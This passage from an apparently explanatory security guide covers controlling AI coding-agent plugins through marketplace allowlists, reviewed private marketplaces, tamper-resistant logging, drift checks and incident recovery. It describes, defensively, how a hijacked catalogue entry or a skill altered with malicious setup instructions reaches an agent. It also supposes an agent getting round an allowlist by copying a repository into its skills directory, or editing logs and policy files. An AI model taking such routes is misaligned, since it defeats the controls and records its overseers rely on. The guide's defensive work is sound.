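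Managed settings apply only to Claude Code, so a firm that uses several agents needs a policy for each. In June 2026, GitHub released a public preview of a Copilot setting with the same name, `strictKnownMarketplaces`. It limits plugin installs in Copilot's command-line client and VS Code to the marketplaces an enterprise has listed. Copilot fetches the policy automatically for users with a licence from the organisation's Business or Enterprise account. An employee who signs in with a personal licence may therefore not be subject to it. GitHub's announcement covers installs but doesn't mention updates or plugins that users already have.

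Cursor administrators on the Teams plan can choose which plugins from the public marketplace their team may use, according to a reply to mscirri in the Cursor forum thread *Controlling Plugins*. Leaving that list empty effectively disables the public marketplace. Approving plugins individually takes more work than approving a whole marketplace, but it gives administrators more control because new plugins in a trusted marketplace don't become available automatically. Cursor also offers a separate marketplace for a team's own plugins.

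Codex has an administrator's file, `requirements.toml`, which PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* pairs with Claude Code's managed settings. It is unclear whether `requirements.toml` can restrict plugin marketplaces, so a firm would need to test this before relying on it.

| Client | Where the administrator sets the limit | What the list contains |
|---|---|---|
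| Claude Code | Managed settings | Marketplaces |
| GitHub Copilot | Enterprise-managed settings (public preview, June 2026) | Marketplaces |
| Cursor Teams | Admin dashboard | Plugins in the public marketplace |
| Codex | `requirements.toml` | Unclear for plugin sources |

### What an allowlist leaves open

An allowlist for marketplaces does not restrict the plugin locations listed inside an approved catalogue. Claude Code checks that team-tools is permitted, then fetches invoice-reader from whatever location the catalogue gives. This is why the contractor's typing mistake could be dangerous. The entry points to a repository that doesn't exist, so a stranger could create one at that address and supply the plugin. The new laptop would install it from the approved marketplace under the expected name. The allowlist would not prevent this, but a lock file would stop the install.

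A catalogue can also replace one plugin with another through Anthropic's `renames` field, which automatically moves users of an old plugin name to a new one. Claude Code shows a one-line notice, loads the plugin under its new name and rewrites the user's settings. If the new entry points to a remote repository, the user must install it once by hand, but a plugin stored inside the marketplace needs no manual installation. This is useful when a developer rebrands a plugin, but the contractor, or someone who had stolen his account, could use the same field to map `invoice-reader` to an unrelated program.

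Files can also reach the agent without passing through a marketplace. Claude Code has separate controls for most of these routes.

| Route | Control |
|---|---|
| A catalogue entry that runs a command to produce the plugin | `disableCommandPluginSources` |
| A startup option that loads a plugin folder for one session | `disableSideloadFlags` |
| Plugins that sync from the user's claude.ai account | `syncClaudeAiPlugins` set to false |
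| MCP servers that the user or a project configures directly | `allowedMcpServers` with `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` |
| Hooks in user or project settings | `allowManagedHooksOnly` |
| A folder copied into the user's skills directory | Write protection on that directory |

These controls also block legitimate uses. Turning off synchronisation stops plugins that the organisation itself distributes through claude.ai. Allowing only managed hooks disables hooks in ordinary plugins too, unless the administrator has force-enabled the plugin. A firm can start with the first two controls, since few bookkeepers would miss what they block, and add others according to what its agents need.

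The skills directory is the easiest way for an agent to bypass the allowlist by accident. An agent that can't install a plugin may download the repository with git and copy its folder there, since this is an ordinary way to set up a skill. This would seem to solve the user's problem, but the allowlist would never have been applied.

### A private marketplace with reviewed copies

An organisation can close the gap inside the catalogue by keeping the plugins themselves in a marketplace it controls. The contractor would copy invoice-reader's files into the team-tools repository and change the plugin's catalogue entry to a path within that repository. New code from the developer would then reach the firm only after somebody copied it, so a stranger who took over her repository could not change anything on the firm's machines.

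For this to work as a control, somebody other than the person making the copy should examine it. A suitable procedure for an update has four steps:

1. The contractor copies the new version into a proposed change.
2. A second person compares it with the approved version and checks any outside addresses it uses.
3. The repository's rules prevent the change from going in without that person's approval.
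4. The administrator releases the new version to users.

The copies have to include whatever the plugin would otherwise download later, such as its dependencies. They can't include a remote MCP server.

Anthropic hosts private marketplaces of this kind for organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans. If a marketplace's repository is on GitHub, it must be private or internal. The service rejects npm packages, zip archives and commands as plugin sources, but it still accepts links to other git repositories, so an administrator who wants only reviewed copies has to avoid those links. Staff can also submit their own plugins, which an administrator reviews before they appear in the organisation's library.

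Automatic synchronisation with GitHub is on by default and can bypass the fourth step. Anthropic's instructions contradict themselves on what triggers it. According to one passage, either a merged change or a direct push does, but according to another, only a merged change with a new version number does. Until that is clear, it is safer to forbid direct pushes to the branch, turn off automatic synchronisation and start each synchronisation by hand. Each synchronisation replaces every plugin in the marketplace, so a change to one plugin can also release unfinished work on another.

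Administrators can make a plugin optional, install it by default or require it. Members can't disable a required plugin, and its hooks run on every member's computer, so a mistake in the review affects everyone. Anthropic also lets Enterprise customers vary access by group, but an employee in two groups gets the more permissive setting. The company warns that these groups are not a security boundary.

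For agents that run in containers, an administrator can build the approved plugins into the image. Claude Code then uses those copies without downloading anything, doesn't update them automatically, and rejects commands to update or remove their marketplace. Updating a plugin requires a new image, so the organisation can review the change when it builds one.

Like any pin, copying can delay security fixes, and if the contractor stops maintaining team-tools, they may never reach the firm.

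### Write protection

On macOS, Linux and Windows, the policy file, `managed-settings.json`, belongs in a system directory that ordinary users can't change. But an administrator on the machine can edit the file, and so can an agent that obtains the same rights. Staff should therefore work from ordinary accounts, and the firm shouldn't let agents run commands as an administrator. Device-management software can also restore the policy on a schedule if somebody changes it.

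Installed plugins need protection too, because Claude Code keeps its copies under the user's home directory, where an agent with the user's rights can alter them. The managed sandbox settings include a list of folders that sandboxed commands can't write to. The firm could add the plugin and skills folders and the user's settings file to that list. It would then need another way to install approved plugins, such as a command that the contractor runs outside the sandbox.

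The marketplace repository needs similar protection, because an agent that can approve and merge its own change to team-tools can add any source to an allowed catalogue. Agents may propose such changes, but their accounts shouldn't have permission to merge them.

### Whether strict lists drive staff to other tools

Critics argue that strict allowlists push staff towards tools the organisation doesn't manage. A bookkeeper who can't get a plugin in Claude Code might paste invoices into a personal account with another agent, where none of the firm's settings apply. The objection is plausible because switching agents takes only a few minutes, but nobody seems to have measured how often allowlists have this effect.

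Suppose that 100 employees each make five unvetted plugin choices a year, or 500 in all. An allowlist stops these choices in the managed client, but ten employees move to an unmanaged one. Those ten would have to make 50 unvetted choices each to bring the total back to 500. However, each bad choice may do more damage outside the managed client, where the firm has no sandbox and no record of what happened. If the damage were five times as great, ten choices each would cancel the allowlist's benefit.

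The result therefore depends on how many people leave and what they take with them, and an organisation can influence both. If it registers the approved marketplaces in advance, the permitted route becomes the quickest. Requests for new plugins should go to a named person who answers within a day or two. The organisation can also give developers a wider list on machines that hold no customer data, and keep the narrow one for staff who handle its accounts.

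An empty allowlist is hardest to defend on these grounds, because it offers staff no approved plugins. It makes sense for a server that runs one fixed task, or for a few days after an attack. But the bookkeeping firm needs invoice-reader every month, and if Claude Code can never install it, someone will look for another way to process the invoices.

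## Records, detection and recovery

An allowlist can't stop every silent change of source. The contractor's catalogue can still point to a stranger's repository, and the agent can copy a folder into the skills directory without using a marketplace. To find and reverse such a change, the bookkeeping firm needs to record each source decision and regularly compare what is installed with what it approved.

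### What to record

The client should record every attempt by a person or an agent to install a plugin from a new source, including attempts the approver refuses. Records of refusals are useful because several requests from different machines for the same unknown publisher's plugin suggest that agents keep finding it in searches.

Claude Code can send some of this information to a central log through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, but this is off by default. The table compares an invented record of the agent's request to install invoice-reader from office-extras with what Claude Code logs about installs, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*.

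| Field | Example | Does Claude Code log it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 16 November 2026, 09:12 UTC | Yes |
| Machine | New laptop | Only if an administrator adds a name |
| Agent session | Session 7f31 | Yes |
| Who or what asked | The agent, while processing invoices | Partly: the user's account, and whether the install came from a shell command or the plugin menu |
| Old source | team-tools; example-developer/invoice-reader | No |
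| New source | office-extras; example-newcomer/invoice-reader | Partly: the marketplace's name, but no addresses |
| Version and content | 3.0.0; commit d18c...77f2; content hash | Partly: the version, if the catalogue declares one |
| Powers gained | A hook that runs after every file edit | Partly: at the next session start, whether the plugin has hooks or MCP servers |
| Approver | Owner of the firm | No |
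| Outcome | Refused | Only completed installs |

For plugins from third-party marketplaces, Claude Code logs the plugin's name and version and the marketplace's name only if an administrator turns on detailed logging. Detailed logging also records the agent's shell commands and whether a user or a setting allowed each one, so the contractor could tell whether the agent or the bookkeeper ran an install command. But shell commands and other tool inputs can contain passwords or customer data, so Anthropic advises using the option only if the log server is approved to hold such data.

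Even without names, the contractor can detect some new plugins. At the start of each session, Claude Code logs every enabled plugin with a hash of its name and marketplace. `invoice-reader@office-extras` and `invoice-reader@team-tools` produce different values, so the contractor can set an alert for any value he hasn't seen before. The hash doesn't cover the plugin's code, so it stays the same if the contractor's catalogue redirects `invoice-reader` to other code.

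Updates are harder to follow. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a September 2026 version of the same guide, matches security questions to log events, with an entry for plugin installs but none for updates, removals or changes to a marketplace's address. An update may still show up as a new version number at the next session start, unless the author changed the code without changing the number. Anthropic leaves all alerting to the customer's own systems, so someone at the firm has to decide which events should trigger an alert.

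### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent runs with the user's rights, so it and its plugins can edit any log file the user can edit. Each event should therefore go immediately to a separate server that lets the laptops add entries but not change or delete them. The client should record a request before loading the plugin, because a hostile plugin could interfere with anything the client writes later.

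Managed settings are the best place to configure event export in Claude Code. If the contractor sets the log server's address there, Claude Code removes conflicting addresses that users have set. He also has to turn on export there, because otherwise a project's shared settings can switch it off. Logging variables set only in the user's terminal are less reliable because Claude Code doesn't pass them to the programs it starts, so an install command that the agent runs in the shell may leave no install event.

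Cloud sessions and Cowork need separate logging settings. Anthropic warns that Cowork's events are "silently dropped" if a network policy keeps its virtual machine from reaching the log server.

A separate server protects past log entries, but new ones may still fail to arrive. A hostile program on the laptop could block the connection, or send false events if it found the server's password. If the bookkeeper has used the agent all day and the server has received nothing, the contractor should investigate.

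### A drift check on the firm's laptops

Drift is a difference between what is installed and what was approved. An event log can miss it, for example when someone edits an installed plugin's files directly. A drift check finds such changes by examining the files themselves:

1. **List.** A program lists everything the agent could load, including plugins, folders in the skills directory, MCP servers and registered marketplaces.
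2. **Compare.** It computes each plugin's content hash from the files on the disk and compares the result with the lock file. It also asks GitHub for the current account and repository numbers.
3. **Classify.** It sorts the differences by how dangerous they could be.
4. **Alert.** It sends urgent findings to the contractor at once and the rest in a daily summary.

The program should run under an administrator's account and read a lock file that the agent can't change. *Skills registry threat models* warns that most lock files for skills, where they exist, record a name and version but not the bytes, so a check against one would miss replaced code. The table shows what the program might find on the firm's laptops.

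| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Every value matches | No drift | None |
| An older approved version of invoice-reader | A missed update | Update it, quickly if the new version fixes a security flaw |
| invoice-reader is missing | A failed install | Repair the install before the agent looks for a substitute |
| The commit matches but the content hash doesn't | An edit to the installed copy, or an addition through the catalogue | Disable the plugin and investigate |
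| invoice-reader came from office-extras | An install without approval | Disable the plugin and investigate |
| An unlisted folder in the skills directory | A copy made by the user or the agent | Disable the skill until someone has reviewed it |
| The files match but the account number has changed | A handover or takeover | Keep the approved copy, hold updates and contact the developer |

The last finding is especially useful because it can reveal a new owner before any of the owner's code reaches the firm.

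The contractor should check the policy as well as the plugins. Since version 2.1.274, Claude Code has logged which sources supplied a session's managed settings. With an additional option, it also logs a hash of the resulting policy. A laptop whose hash differs from the others is running under a different policy, which could mean that the marketplace allowlist isn't in force there.

### How often to check, and what a check misses

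If an unapproved change happens at a random time and stays in place, a check every *T* hours finds it after *T*/2 hours on average. That is 12 hours for a daily check and 30 minutes for an hourly one. A small firm could reasonably check daily and at the start of each session. A company whose agents can reach customer databases has more reason to check hourly.

Even frequent checks are likely to miss files that disappear quickly. In the skills.sh campaign, one part of the malware deleted its downloaded program after 60 seconds, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. An hourly check would have had about a 1-in-60 chance of running while the program was on the disk. The altered skill that led to the download stayed there, so a check could still have found it.

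A drift check also misses changes in what a plugin fetches at run time, such as a remote MCP server's answers. A client could store a hash of the server's list of tools and their descriptions, and report when the hash changes. To detect changes in the answers themselves, the firm depends on network logs, where a request to an unfamiliar address may be the only sign.

Like a pin, a drift check can't reveal that a plugin was already harmful when the firm approved it.

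### Why removal from a registry isn't enough

Skills.sh first recorded installs of the copied skills on 5 July 2026, when their files were still harmless. The attackers added malicious setup instructions on 11 July. Vercel and Microsoft removed the listings and repositories on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs, but by then the malicious instructions had been available for 22 days.

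The removal stopped new installs from those listings, but an agent on a machine that had fetched the altered skill on 20 July could still read and follow its instructions. Zenity Labs warns that copies may also remain in other repositories and catalogues.

The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, Python's public package index. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. A single attacker's results show that malware can last much longer where fewer people are looking for it, but they can't establish a general difference between registries.

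Users may never learn that a registry has removed a skill they installed. *Skills registry threat models* (2026) asks whether a registry can make clients refuse a bad version, tell affected users that they have it, and show who downloaded it. A registry that just lists git addresses can usually only delete the entry. Cursor promises to remove a risky plugin from its marketplace immediately, but its security page doesn't mention copies users have already installed.

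Mistaken removals can also cause harm. Several registries hide everything a publisher owns when they ban the account, according to *Skills registry threat models*, so a false alarm about one plugin can hide all of the publisher's plugins. If that happened to invoice-reader's developer, the firm's new laptop would again be unable to install the plugin, and the agent on it might look for a replacement.

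### Recovery steps

Suppose the drift check finds the invoice-reader from office-extras on the new laptop. The contractor should proceed in this order:

1. **Disable the plugin.** He closes the agent's sessions, turns the plugin off and disconnects the laptop from the network, since malware may keep running after the agent stops.
2. **Preserve evidence.** He copies the plugin's files, the settings, the agent's session transcripts and the relevant logs to another device before deleting anything.
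3. **Restore the approved version.** He reinstalls invoice-reader from the source in the lock file and checks its content hash. If malicious code ran, he has to reinstall the whole machine first.
4. **Replace exposed credentials.** From a clean device, he changes every password and access key the plugin could have read, and cancels the old ones.
5. **Find other affected machines.** He searches the logs and the other laptops for the plugin's content hash, its source and any network address it contacted.
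6. **Block the source.** He adds office-extras to the blocklist.

The contractor can lose evidence by waiting, because Claude Code automatically deletes session transcripts after 30 days by default. A transcript from 11 July, the day the skills.sh copies became malicious, could have been deleted by mid-August, possibly before many users had heard of the attack.

The hardest decision is how much to replace. Zenity Labs advises treating the agent and its host as compromised if the malicious code ran. If the skill was only installed or used, the owner should investigate, and replace any credentials the malware could have reached unless it is clear that no malicious code ran. The skills.sh malware searched more than 100 places for credentials, so replacing only the password for the firm's accounting software would not have been enough.

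If two people are available, one can start replacing credentials from a clean device while the other preserves the evidence, because a thief may use a stolen password within minutes. An organisation with many machines should also block the source much earlier, before more of its agents install the plugin.

Red Hat recommends that plugin maintainers have a written plan to contain an incident, identify and withdraw the affected releases, notify users, repair the damage and review what happened. It also suggests that they document what a plugin reads and which commands send data out. The contractor could compare that document with the firm's network logs to recognise abnormal behaviour.

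### Published guidance

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its top ten for agentic applications, released on 9 December 2025, includes a supply-chain entry, ASI04. According to Zealynx's *OWASP ASI04 Explained*, the entry covers third-party tools and other components that are malicious, compromised or impersonated, and uses the postmark-mcp attack as its worked example. The entry therefore covers more than changes of source, since postmark-mcp's publisher stayed the same.

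PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04* argues that a fixed inventory of software components can't catch poisoning in material an agent loads while running. A lock file has the same limit. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* recommends continuously verifying the integrity of plugins. A drift check does this for plugin files. Both companies sell security services, and this advice is their interpretation of the OWASP list.

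Government advice also supports keeping records. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC and others, 2026), a joint publication by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to anticipate failures and establish "ongoing visibility and assurance". This aim is sound, but administrators need more detail to act on it.

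In its guidance on malicious plugins, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping an inventory of enabled plugins, their versions and what they connect to. It also recommends logging when someone enables a plugin, which permissions the plugin receives, its tool calls and any unusual outbound connections. The inventory would be more useful if it also recorded each plugin's source and content hash, because a replacement published by a stranger can have the same name and version.

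The centre's plan for a suspicious plugin is to disable it, replace credentials, review the logs and find out what the plugin could access. The centre also recommends separate accounts and limited access keys for plugins, which make recovery easier because the firm can cancel invoice-reader's key without interrupting anything else.

### Whether records help only afterwards

A record doesn't stop an attack. Red Hat says its incident plan and documentation shorten the time it takes to contain an incident but don't prevent one. How much records help depends on the kind of harm.

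Records may deter people inside the organisation. An employee is less likely to bypass the allowlist if the log will show their name, and the contractor has a reason to edit the catalogue carefully. The approval controls remain necessary because a stranger using a stolen account has little to fear from a log, and an agent can't be expected to behave better because of one.

Records are most useful against harm that continues over time. Suppose an unapproved invoice-reader sends a copy of every invoice to a stranger, and the firm processes 20 invoices a day. If the firm learns of the problem after 22 days, the stranger has 440 invoices. With a daily drift check and an immediate response to its alert, the stranger would get about 10 on average.

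That advantage is smaller when a plugin steals a password within its first minute, because earlier detection then only reduces the time the thief can use the password before the firm replaces it. Neither a record nor a restored plugin can retrieve invoices that have already left the firm. The firm can use the log to find which sessions used the plugin, and therefore which customers it may have to tell.
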